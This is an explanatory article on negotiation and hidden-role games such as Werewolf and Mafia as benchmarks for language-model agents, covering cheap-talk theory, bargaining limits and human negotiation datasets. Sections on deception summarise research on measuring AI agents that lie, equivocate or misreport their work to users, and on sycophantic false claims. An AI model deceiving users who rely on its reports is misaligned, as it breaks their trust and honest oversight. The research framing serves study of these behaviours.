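# Negotiation and Hidden-Information Games as Benchmarks for Dialogue Agents

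## What these benchmarks are and how they work

A dialogue agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by conversing in ordinary language. Negotiation and hidden-information games test the agent in conversation with a counterpart, which can be a person, another language model or a scripted program. The counterpart knows something that the agent does not, and may gain by keeping quiet or lying about it. For example, a seller knows the lowest price she would take, and a player in a game of Werewolf knows that he is a werewolf. The benchmark scores the agent on the outcome, such as the price it got or whether its side won, and sometimes on how accurately it guessed what the counterpart was hiding.

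Two small games, one from economics and one from the parlour, contain nearly all the machinery of the larger ones.

### A sale

A seller will accept 60 or more for an item, and a buyer will pay up to 100. Each knows only its own limit, which economists call a reservation price. The difference between the two limits, 40, is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal. The price determines how the parties divide it. At a price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60. Without a deal, neither gains anything.

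Suppose the seller lists the item at 120 and the buyer offers 50. The seller comes down to 90 and mentions another interested customer. The buyer goes up to 70 and says that is all the money it has. The seller proposes 75, and the buyer accepts. The buyer gains 25 and the seller 15, so the buyer gets 62.5% of the surplus, partly by falsely saying it had only 70.

If the buyer's limit had been 50, no price would have suited both parties, and the right outcome would have been no deal. Neither side knows at the outset which situation it is in. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) deliberately include both situations in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where a deal can benefit both sides in about 65% of scenarios. Negotiations last at most ten rounds. A deal beyond a party's own limit gives that party a payoff of minus infinity, which makes the limit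 a hard constraint.

### A night and a day of Werewolf

Werewolf is a hidden-role game (or social deduction game), in which a secret minority works against an uninformed majority. The version below is from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform where language models play one another. Eight players receive secret roles: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. The werewolves know who each other are, but everyone else knows only their own role. The other six players win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

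In an example game, the werewolves are Ada and Bruno, the seer is Clara, the doctor is David, and the villagers are Emma, Felix, Greta and Hugo. At night the doctor moves first, and David chooses to protect Emma. Clara then investigates Bruno and learns that he is a werewolf. The werewolves move last, voting one after the other on a victim. Ada votes for Felix, and Bruno sees her vote and agrees. Felix is eliminated because David protected Emma instead of him. If the werewolves had split their vote, nobody would have been eliminated.

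In the morning the moderator announces Felix's death and reveals that he was a villager. The seven survivors speak in turn, for no more than two rounds. If Clara tells the others about Bruno, she also tells the werewolves whom to kill next, and nobody can check her claim. Suppose she does, and Bruno replies that he is the real seer and Clara is the werewolf. The players vote in sequence, and Clara is exiled with four of the seven votes. The moderator reveals her role, so the village learns that Bruno lied, but it has lost its seer. Six players remain, two of them werewolves. If the village loses two more of its own before it exiles a werewolf, the werewolves win.

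David may not protect himself, or protect the same player two nights in a row. Without the second restriction, a seer could reveal herself on the first morning, and David could protect her every night while she named one werewolf after another, leaving the players little to argue about.

### The parts of an environment

*MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition between language-model agents, formally describes the structure both games share. The environment holds a hidden state, s, which contains everything true in the game at that moment. A separate function for each player turns the state into an observation, the text that player may read. The player responds with an action, and the environment checks that the move is allowed and computes the next state. Players receive rewards only at the end of the game.

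| Part | In the sale | In Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Both limits, 60 and 100 | All eight roles, the doctor's choice |
| Private observation | A party's own limit | A player's own role, the seer's findings, the werewolves' knowledge of each other |
| Message | "70 is all I have" | Claims and accusations in the debate |
| Binding action | An offer, an acceptance, a walk-out | A vote, a protection, an investigation |
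| Payoff | The distance between price and limit | A win or a loss for the whole team |
| Counterpart | The other trader | The other seven players |
| Harness | Software that registers offers and counts rounds | Software that filters what each player sees and collects votes |
| Score | Share of surplus, rate of deals, broken limits | Wins, with allowance for the role |

The harness is the software that presents the game to a model, prompts it for a move and handles replies it can't interpret, and it can distort the rest of the benchmark. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' version of Werewolf, a model receives the rules, its role, a log of events and its current task. It returns one field of private reasoning, which no other player sees, and one containing a public action. If the reply is still unreadable after several attempts, the player forfeits the turn. Other environments silently correct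 an invalid move or end the game immediately. When one player's illegal move ends the game, the opponent can win without playing better, and *MINDGAMES* warns that a ranking may then reward models merely for staying in the game.

How much a score can explain depends on the agent's counterpart. If an agent does badly against another language model, it may have bargained poorly, or the other model may have been unusually stubborn in that negotiation. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second model with a program whose behaviour is completely specified. Before each negotiation, the program draws a private type, which consists of a reservation price, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The agent sees only prices and messages, while the evaluator also sees the type and knows the rule that produced each reply. Every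 agent faces the same program, so differences in results come from the agents. The evaluator can compute the best possible play against that program, but it may not be the best play against a person.

A single score can also obscure which of two weaknesses an agent has. TERMS-Bench computes the average share of surplus an agent takes over all negotiations in which a deal was possible, which equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share within agreements. An agent that walks away too often, closing eight deals in ten and taking half the surplus in each, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that closes all ten but concedes too much, taking 40% of the surplus, gets the same score. Negotiations in which no deal was possible need a separate count, because any agreement there is a mistake by at least one party.

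Zhang and colleagues rerun the same negotiations but give the agent more information. In one condition, they tell it the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's type, given the conversation so far. In another, they tell it the type itself. If the probabilities help, the agent had been drawing poor inferences from the conversation. If it still falls short when it knows the type, it has trouble acting on what it knows. In Werewolf, the corresponding difficulty is that results depend partly on luck in the draw of roles and teammates, which rating systems try to remove.

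### Why a message and an action need separate records

In free conversation, a number is ambiguous. When a buyer writes that it "could perhaps see 80 working", it may be making an offer, raising a hypothetical or quoting the going rate. Bergemann and colleagues point out that unless the meaning is clear, nobody can compute a payoff or even establish that the parties agreed. They therefore give the agent separate commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, and quit. Only offers and acceptances are binding. Messages can flatter, threaten or inform, but they don't change the price on offer.

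Separate records also let an analyst check whether an agent's claims were true, which matters more for studying deception. In the sale above, the message log contains the buyer's claim that 70 was all it had, the action log contains its acceptance of 75, and the hidden state contains its true limit of 100. Together, these records show that the claim was false. An analyst could not check the claim from the conversation alone, and the final price alone would show only that the buyer got a good bargain. Game Arena's Werewolf environment stores each vote, message and use of a power with a list of permitted viewers, so an analyst can reconstruct what each player knew when Bruno called himself the seer.

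### Three relations between the parties

The counterpart in a hidden-information game may or may not be an opponent, depending on whether it gains from the agent's ignorance and whether it volunteers what it knows.

In open cooperation, the counterpart wants the agent to succeed and shares as much information as it can. Codenames is a word game in which two teams each have a pair of partners who cooperate this way. One partner sees which words on the board belong to the team and must guide the other to them with clues made up of one word and a number. Much information stays hidden, but only because the rules limit the clues so tightly.

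Cooperative withholding is a working label, not an established term, for the behavior of a counterpart that wants the agent to succeed and answers truthfully, but reveals only what the agent asks for. For example, a traveller asks an assistant for a flight to Lisbon. She cannot leave before noon, but will say so only if the assistant asks about times. The assistant doesn't ask and books a 7 a.m. flight, so she gains nothing by withholding the information. The agent's task is elicitation, which means getting a counterpart to reveal what it knows by asking questions, and it can trust the answers.

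An adversarial counterpart gains, at least in part, when the agent believes something false or fails to learn something true. Almost anything the village gets right about Bruno hurts him. The seller's interests are more mixed, because she wants a deal as much as the buyer does and would lose if she misled it so badly that it left. Yet if the buyer believes that her limit is 85, it may agree to pay 88 when it would otherwise have held out for 75. Bargaining of this sort is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Asking still helps against such a counterpart, but the agent must also judge whether to believe the answer and must keep its own secret. Game theory makes separate predictions about how much talk can convey with each kind of counterpart.

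The relation between players can differ between pairs in the same game. Ada and Bruno cooperate openly every night. Clara and Emma are on the same side, but Clara may still hide her role because the werewolves would hear anything she told Emma.

### Lying, equivocation, omission and error

An agent can end up with a false belief without anyone having lied to it. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a car with a faulty transmission. An owner who says the transmission works great, knowing it doesn't, is lying, and one who never mentions the fault is misleading by omission. The paper studies a third technique, paltering, which is actively making true statements to create a mistaken impression. An owner asked about the transmission might truthfully answer that the car crossed the Alps last summer.

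Equivocation is closely related to lying, but it misleads through vague or evasive statements that aren't false, such as "Cars of that age all have their quirks." Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call all technically true but misleading statements pragmatic distortion. The distinction from lying matters in practice because an agent that checks each sentence for truth would catch a lie but miss equivocation. Researchers studying gameplay need the distinction too. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, sorts deceptive talk in the hidden-role game Among Us into equivocation and falsification.

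A false statement can also be a mistake. An owner whose mechanic wrongly passed the transmission as sound will say the same thing as the liar, without meaning to deceive anyone. With language models, such errors are common and hard to tell apart from deception. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user a food supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same output could come from a model that lacks the facts, one that learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or one pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would serve.

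Researchers therefore define deception differently. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so researchers must show what the model believes. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically produces false beliefs, and treat its origin as a separate empirical question. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of agents that carry out everyday computer tasks and report back to a user, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) leave intent aside and compare the agent's report with what it had observed by the time it wrote. A failure that the agent reports faithfully does not count as deception. If the agent runs code in one turn, they treat it as knowing the feedback only from the next turn on.

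This third test suits games well. Bruno's role was in his own log from the first night, so his claim to be the seer contradicts information the environment had given him. The claim could still be a mistake rather than a lie, since a language model can lose track of a long game and misstate what it has read.

Judging an omission also requires a standard for what the speaker owed the listener. AgentDecept counts a silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact and its report implied completeness or otherwise called for disclosure. By that standard, a seller who keeps her limit of 60 to herself is not concealing it, because no one expects a bargainer to announce her limit. Context also affects how lies are judged. Zhang and colleagues observe that deception can be an expected part of a social game, whereas deceiving a user who delegates a routine task and relies on the report is a breach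 of trust.

### Why researchers use games

Most conversations have no correct answer to score an agent against. Human judges disagree about whether an agent handled a difficult customer well, and language models used as judges have biases, such as favoring long answers. In a game, the evaluator knows the players' roles and limits from the start. The rules determine the result, and the game's record shows the winner or the price.

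The second attraction is that opponents can improve. A fixed set of questions stops distinguishing between strong models once they all answer nearly every question correctly, and the questions may leak into later models' training data. A game of Werewolf gets harder as the other seven players get better. This also makes its scores relative, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows who the other players were.

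Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add a safety argument for Werewolf, which lets researchers study how a model deceives, and how well it detects deception, without a real victim. The main reservation is that an agent with a good score may have learned habits that suit one game and little about dishonest counterparts in general. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), treats strong performance within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

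No single type of study covers all of this. Game theory describes what rational parties would say and believe. Records of human bargaining show what people do, and games against people test whether agents can play at a human level. Tournaments between models produce many games, while controlled experiments isolate one skill at a time. Direct measures of deception compare an agent's statements with what it knows, regardless of who won. Studies of assistants whose users answer truthfully but volunteer nothing offer a contrast.

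## What game theory predicts about talk with hidden information

How much a listener should believe a message depends on what the speaker gains from being believed. Game theorists study this by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. In equilibrium, the listener knows what a speaker with each possible secret would say and draws the right conclusions from the message, and the speaker chooses its words knowing this.

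### When talk costs nothing

Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Most of what a seller or a werewolf says is cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a rational listener can learn from it when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

Suppose a mechanic inspects a car and learns how much work it needs. Call this amount m, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner hears his report and orders an amount of work y. She wants y to equal m, and her loss is the squared error, (y − m)². The mechanic wants slightly more work than the car needs, so his loss is (y − m − b)², where b = 0.1 is his bias.

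Exact honesty can't last, because if the owner took every number at face value, a mechanic who found 0.5 would say 0.6 and get the order he wanted. A vague report can last because it leaves him no way to exaggerate by just a little. Suppose he says "minor" when m is below some cutoff a, and "major" otherwise. The owner orders the average of the reported range, which is a/2 for "minor" and (1 + a)/2 for "major". A mechanic who finds exactly a must consider the two orders equally good, or some mechanics with m close to a would switch words. His preferred order, a + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between them, at 0.25 + a/2, which gives a = 0.3. The owner orders 0.15 when she hears "minor" and 0.65 when she hears "major".

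Her average squared error falls from 0.083 with no report to 0.031 with this one. The mechanic's average loss is 0.01 more than hers in both cases, so the report helps him as much as it helps her. He would do even better if he could commit to telling the exact truth, but cheap talk gives him no way to do so.

With more than two words, the same condition holds at every cut and makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. At b = 0.1 the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the mechanic can usefully have at most two words. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which gives the owner no information. These are upper limits, and there is always an equilibrium in which the owner ignores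 the mechanic and the mechanic, knowing this, talks at random.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium reports take this interval form under much more general conditions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem still holds.

When interests are completely opposed, talk has no value. In a simple example, one player hides a coin in one hand and wins if a guesser picks the other. If the word "left" made the guesser likelier to choose left, the hider would say it whenever the coin was in his right hand. The general argument is that talk can't leave the guesser worse off on average, because she can ignore it, or better off, because the hider can say the same thing wherever the coin is. The interests of Bruno, the werewolf who claimed to be the seer, are almost completely opposed to the village's. A seller, whose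 interests are mixed, is closer to the mechanic.

Lu (2017) studied games with several informed speakers and considered only equilibria that survive small errors in what the speakers observe. The listener still can't learn everything, but it helps to consult speakers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. *Noisy talk* shows that a small amount of random error in transmission can make the parties better off in the example above, for almost every size of bias. When the owner hears "minor", she has to allow for the chance that it is a garbled "major", so she orders a bit more work, which makes the mechanic more willing to say "minor".

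### When a party can stay silent but cannot lie

The prediction changes completely if the speaker can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting the study of parties who may withhold information but can't misstate it.

Suppose a seller has a car that is equally likely to be worth 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500. She has an inspection certificate that shows its value, and she may disclose or withhold it. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect the car to be worth. If no seller disclosed, every car would sell for the average, 300. Sellers of cars worth 400 and 500 would do better by disclosing. Buyers would then infer that any undisclosed car is worth at most 300, and pay the new average, 200. The seller of a 300 car would now disclose too, and the price of an undisclosed car would drop to 150. The seller of a 200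 car would then do the same, so buyers would know that any undisclosed car is worth 100. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers learn every car's value even though no seller is required to disclose it.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. If a certificate costs 60, the seller of a car worth 200 would net only 140 by showing it, but she would get 150 by staying silent along with the seller of the worst car. Unravelling also stops early if some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose half of them never had an inspection and don't know what their car is worth. Buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding something, so they pay about 257 for a car whose seller stays silent. Sellers who know their cars are worth 100 or 200 stay silent, and the other informed sellers disclose.

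The buyers must also know which way the seller would like to mislead them. They can treat silence as bad news because they know every seller wants a higher price. Clara, the seer in the earlier game of Werewolf, stays silent because werewolves are listening, and a village that read her silence as guilt would exile its best player. The traveller who doesn't mention that she can't leave before noon has no motive for hiding it, so an assistant can simply ask her instead of applying the unravelling argument to her silence.

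The most common obstacle in the games researchers use is that players can't prove their claims. A seller has no document showing her lowest acceptable price, and a villager usually can't show anyone a role card. Their claims are again cheap talk, except where the rules require a fact to be revealed, as when a moderator announces an exiled player's role.

### The cost of a possible lie

So far the informed party has chosen what to talk about. In the Rényi–Ulam game, which the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently, the listener chooses. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions.

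If the answers are true, each well-chosen question halves the set of candidates, so twenty questions are enough for up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if one answer may be false. The blog post *a conjecture of ulam* (2014) starts from a crude solution that takes at most 41 questions: ask each question twice, and ask it a third time if the two answers disagree, which can happen only once.

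A counting argument limits how much better the questioner can do. With q questions, each candidate number is compatible with q + 1 sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place the lie could fall. No sequence may fit two candidates, so a million times q + 1 can't exceed 2^q, the number of possible sequences. With 24 questions, 25 million sequences are needed but fewer than 17 million exist. With 25, 26 million are needed and about 33.6 million exist, so the questioner needs at least 25 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that meeting this condition is also sufficient when the number of candidates is even, so 25 is the exact answer.

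A smaller case shows how the extra questions locate a lie. Theorem of the Day, a website of illustrated theorems, describes a scheme that finds one of 16 numbers in seven questions when one answer may be a lie. One version first asks for the number's four binary digits. The other three questions check whether certain digits add up to an odd number: the second, third and fourth; the first, third and fourth; and the first, second and fourth. For the number 11, or 1011 in binary, the true answers to these checks are even, odd and even. If the answerer lies about the third digit, the questioner hears 1001. The first two checks then contradict those digits, while the last agrees. Only a false third digit produces that pattern, so the questioner corrects it.

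Allowing one lie in a million-number search therefore adds five questions, provided the questioner knows there will be at most one. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) classifies many variants by the questions allowed, how far they may depend on earlier answers, and the limits on the answerer. If the permitted number of lies grows with the length of the conversation, the search may become impossible. With two candidates left, the questioner can repeat one question and go by the majority as long as fewer than half of the answers may be false, but with three or more candidates, no strategy works once a third of the answers may be false.

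To see why, call three of the candidates A, B and C. Any yes/no question separates at most one of them from the other two. The answerer gives the answer that is true for at least two of them, so each answer is false for at most one. He continues until the answers that are false for one candidate, say A, reach the limit of a third of all the planned answers. From then on he ignores A and divides the remaining false answers between B and C. The total number of answers is just small enough to keep both within the limit, so B and C both remain possible at the end, whatever the questioner asks.

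Werewolf doesn't limit the number of lies, so Bruno may answer every question falsely. A questioner can still catch him contradicting something it knows from another source, but asking more questions won't by itself reveal the truth. The same arithmetic applies to an honest counterpart who makes mistakes, which is the noisy communication problem that originally interested Rényi and Ulam.

### Bargaining when both limits are private

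In the sale described earlier, the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. Suppose instead that each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that each party knows only its own. In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple procedure in which both parties name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

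Neither the buyer nor the seller will name its true limit. If a buyer with limit v raises its bid p by one unit, it gains some additional deals, each worth v − p to it, but pays half a unit more in every deal it would have made anyway. If asks are spread evenly upward from a lowest ask, c, the gain and the loss balance when v − p = (p − c)/2, so the best bid is (2v + c)/3. By the same reasoning, a seller with limit s asks (2s + d)/3, where d is the highest bid any buyer makes.

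The lowest ask comes from a seller whose limit is 0, so c = d/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer whose limit is 100, so d = (200 + c)/3. Solving the two equations gives c = 25 and d = 75. The buyer bids (2v + 25)/3, the seller asks (2s + 75)/3, and they trade only if v exceeds s by at least 25, a quarter of the range.

If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the seller asks 65, the buyer bids 75, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit were 80, the buyer would bid about 62 and the deal would fail, although both could have gained from any price between 60 and 80. The deal fails even though neither party makes a mistake, because each gains on average by shading its price.

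The total loss depends on the gap between the limits, written here as a fraction g of the range. A positive gap of size g has probability density 1 − g, so the average possible gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The parties trade only when g is at least 1/4, which gives them an average gain of 9/64. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. They lose only about 16% despite missing seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals, because the deals they miss have the smallest gains.

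The procedure has other equilibria, including one in which both parties treat 50 as the only possible price and trade whenever that price suits both. This equilibrium realises 75% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can realise all the possible gains if the limits are independent, their possible ranges overlap, each party pursues its own gain and may refuse to take part, and no outsider pays a subsidy. When the limits are spread evenly over the same range, the most that any procedure can achieve is 84%.

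A pair of agents that misses some profitable deals in a negotiation benchmark may therefore be bargaining as well as two self-interested strangers can. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest models failed to capture. The 84% figure applies only to one bidding procedure and one distribution of limits. Haggling over many rounds needs its own calculation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares nine models against one such calculation.

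### A hidden minority

Werewolf adds a difficulty, because the villagers don't know which players are werewolves. The game is also commonly called Mafia, with mafiosi in place of werewolves. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) began by analysing a version without a seer or a doctor.

In a five-player game of Mafia that has one mafioso and starts with the day, a village that votes at random has a 1/5 chance of catching him in the first vote. If it misses, he removes a villager overnight, leaving three players, and the village has a 1/3 chance of catching him the next day. If it misses again, he removes the last villager. The mafioso wins with probability 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, so the village wins with probability 7/15, or about 47%.

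Braverman and colleagues proved that the village can't do better than random voting in this version. A mafioso can say or do anything a villager is supposed to say or do during the day, so villagers can't tell them apart through discussion. The village can also guarantee that the vote is random. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players selects the victim. Villagers can enforce the result as long as they outvote the mafia. The announcements must be simultaneous because a mafioso who spoke last could choose a number that selects a villager.

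In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, Migdał (2010) derived exact formulas for random play. A lone mafioso among n players wins with a probability of roughly 1/√n. With m mafiosi, about m/√n survive to the end on average, so the sides are evenly matched when m is on the order of √n, as Braverman and colleagues had already proved. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) use random play as the zero point for scoring groups of language models. They put the balance at about 0.65√n mafiosi, so in a group of 100, six or seven have an even chance against more than ninety villagers.

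The square root arises because the village acts in only half of the rounds. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves a more general conjecture by Braverman and colleagues: if the majority acts in a fraction α of the rounds, the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia has about n^α members. Small changes in the number of players also affect win rates. In Migdał's version, where a coin toss decides a tied vote, a lone mafioso wins 37.5% of games with four players but 40.6% with nine, despite the five additional villagers, because four is even and nine is odd. Comparing raw win rates between benchmarks with different numbers of players can therefore mislead.

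Adding one detective (Mafia's name for the seer) means that the mafia needs a fixed share of the population, rather than its square root, to have a real chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues found that the detective's most useful knowledge is who the innocent players are. In their strategy, the detective compiles a list of cleared villagers, sends it to them in encrypted form and then asks the village to eliminate him. His death reveals that he was innocent. This makes his list credible rather than cheap talk, and the cleared villagers then vote as a bloc.

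Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, gives the first provably optimal strategy for a game with a detective. It covers the case of one mafioso. All the players use cryptography to post anonymous messages at the start, and the detective's message sets an order of elimination that leaves him out. The mafioso has to pose as either a villager or a detective. If he poses as a detective, everyone except him and the real detective must be a villager, and with five or more players he is sure to lose. If he poses as a villager, the only detective message is the real one, so the village can trust it. Working through Brand's rules for five players gives the village a 5/6 chance of winning, compared with 7/15 without a detective. The argument fails with two mafiosi because one can pose as a villager and the other as a detective. The optimal strategy for that case is still unknown.

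The right definition of equilibrium for hidden-role games in general was unclear until *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed one. In this definition, the uninformed team fixes its strategy first, and the informed team knows that strategy and responds to it as well as possible. The reverse order would make the game trivial, because villagers who already knew the werewolves' strategy could agree on a password that the werewolves had no plan for and expose them in the first round.

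They computed exact win rates under optimal play for Avalon, in which a good team tries to complete three of five missions and hidden opponents try to sabotage them. With five players, two of them opponents, the good team wins 30% of games. Adding Merlin, a good player who knows who the opponents are, raises this to two thirds, even though the opponents win if they identify Merlin at the end. The good team would win exactly two thirds of games if it always completed three missions and the opponents then guessed Merlin at random from its three members.

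These values assume that players can communicate privately and combine their secrets using cryptographic protocols. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal talk in such games to look nothing like ordinary language, so a transcript full of persuasive argument may still be far from optimal. Details of the set-up that seem trivial can also decide the result. In one of their examples, two good players and one bad player elect a winner, and the good team can win at most two thirds of the time. If the two good role cards carry different labels, the good team can win every time. Everyone announces a label, and the group elects a player whose label nobody else has claimed. The bad player can copy only one of the good labels, so the good player with the other label is elected. A harness that gives players distinguishable role descriptions could change a game's value in the same way.

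### Assumptions that language models may break

The theorems describe parties who pursue their payoffs without error. Bergemann and colleagues report that language models accept deals beyond their own limits and fail to walk away when no good deal exists, and attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness. A rational bargainer would do neither, so the formulas for bids and asks may not describe a model's offers, even if its results happen to average near 84%.

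An equally important departure from the theory is honesty that doesn't benefit the speaker. Cheap talk between opponents carries no information in equilibrium because the speaker would exploit any trust it met. But a model trained to be truthful may reveal its limit or its role when lying would serve it better, and a listener who dismissed its words on theoretical grounds would lose good information. Models also sometimes mislead by mistake and gain nothing from it. The listener can't deduce such behavior from the speaker's incentives, so it has to learn how that particular speaker behaves.

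The results on Mafia also assume that a mafioso can sound exactly like a villager. Migdał deliberately leaves out blushing and every other sign that gives people away. Language models also give themselves away. In the first games that Huang and Xiao ran, before the agents had written any notes for later games, mafiosi claimed to be ordinary citizens much less often than real citizens did, and first-day votes fell on mafiosi far more often than chance would predict. The village in those games did better than the theorem allows because the mafiosi failed to imitate villagers.

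Other assumptions concern what the parties know and can compute. The owner knows the mechanic's bias, the questioner knows how many lies to expect, and the bargainers know how the other side's limit is distributed. A model usually gets only a paragraph of rules and has to guess the rest. A model chatting in turns also won't carry out the encrypted exchanges that the best hidden-role strategies need unless someone gives it the tools.

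Finally, Carminati and colleagues rule out any secret that the good players share before the roles are dealt. But copies of one language model share all their training. If one model plays all the villagers and another plays the werewolves, the villagers' common habits of phrasing might act as such a secret and let them recognise one another. In self-play, copies of a single model play every role, so the werewolves have the same habits and the villagers lose that advantage.

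## Recorded human negotiations and lies, and the agents trained on them

Researchers study how people bargain and lie by paying strangers to negotiate or play a game by text and keeping the transcripts. They have also used these transcripts to train agents.

### Three collections of bargaining

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had pairs of people divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The task was easy to score but gave the players little to discuss. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, wanted richer talk, so they built CraigslistBargain from real advertisements for second-hand goods, cars and housing. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, aimed for both easy scoring and richer talk by having people play campsite neighbours dividing supplies. All three groups hired their players on Amazon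 Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| | Deal or No Deal | CraigslistBargain | CaSiNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Divide five to seven items of three kinds | Agree on a price for an advertised item | Divide three packages each of food, water and firewood |
| Private information | Each player's values for the items | The buyer's target price | Each player's order of priorities |
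| Dialogues | 5,808 | 6,682 | 1,030 |
| Pay | $0.15, plus $0.05 for a maximum score | Paid crowd work, rate not stated | $2, plus 8.33 cents per point |
| Labels | The final division | Moves such as "propose" and "counter", assigned by simple rules | Nine persuasion strategies, marked by experts in 396 dialogues |

How players were paid affects how far the records can be trusted as evidence of serious bargaining. In Deal or No Deal, all the items together are worth 10 points to each player, and a failed negotiation is worth nothing. But only players with a maximum score earned the bonus, so a player who refused a 4-point deal lost no money. In CaSiNo, players earned cash for every point, and if one walked away, both received the equivalent of 5 points out of a possible 36.

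CraigslistBargain has less hidden information than the sale described earlier, because only the buyer has a secret target price, set at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. In one dialogue, a seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer offers $150, the seller asks for $245 with free delivery, and they settle on $225 delivered. He and colleagues encouraged players to embellish the goods, and many also embellished their own circumstances. One buyer pleaded for a discount, saying her mother was very sick. Such claims can't be checked against the record, so the collection shows how people persuade but not how often they lie.

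CaSiNo records both players' priorities, so more of what they say can be checked. Players get 5 points for each package of their top-ranked item, 4 for their second and 3 for their last. In one dialogue, the first player ranks water highest and firewood lowest, while the second ranks food highest and water lowest. The first player soon admits to wanting water and not caring about fires. The second replies that water is "a little important to us too", which is mild equivocation because it is true but suggests that water is more than their lowest priority. They end up with 19 and 22 points. Their total of 41 is within one point of the maximum, mainly because the first player was candid about firewood.

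Chawla and colleagues' labels mark the kind of argument a player makes, such as asking about preferences, pleading a need or belittling the other side's need, but not whether the argument was honest. The three annotators agreed closely on when a player was pleading on someone else's behalf, scoring 0.89 where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.42 on empathy and on attempts to coordinate, so the researchers left those two labels out of their analysis.

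### How the Deal or No Deal agent learned

Lewis and colleagues built their agent in three steps, starting with imitation. They turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's point of view. Each example contained the number and value of each kind of item, the conversation with each message's writer marked, and the final division. Without needing labels for what the messages meant, a neural network learned to predict each next word from the values and the words so far, and then to state what the parties had agreed.

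The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Imitation favours likely replies, and there are far fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counter-offer, so "Deal" is often the most likely single reply even when a counter-offer would earn more.

The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The agent negotiated 4,086 times against a frozen copy of the imitation model. After each negotiation, the training procedure compared the agent's score with its running average. If the average was 6, a score of 8 made every word the agent had written more likely in similar circumstances, and a score of 3 made those words less likely. The last word counted most, and the weight fell by 5% for each step back, so a word ten steps earlier counted about 60% as much.

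The third step changed how the agent chose its replies in conversation. Before each turn it drafted ten candidate replies. For each one, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' words itself, and calculated its average final score. It then sent the candidate with the highest average. (The calculation also marked down endings in which the two sides might record different deals, since both would then score zero.)

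Suppose the agent can accept an offer worth 6 points or demand a division worth 8. If the simulated partner gives in four times out of five and otherwise walks away, the demand is worth 6.4 points on average, so the agent makes it. If real people would walk away two times out of five, the demand is worth 4.8 on average, and the agent should have accepted the offer.

Lewis and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the agents on people, who believed they were negotiating with other people:

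| Agent | Average score, agent and person | Negotiations ending in a deal | Agent's average when a deal was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With simulation | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

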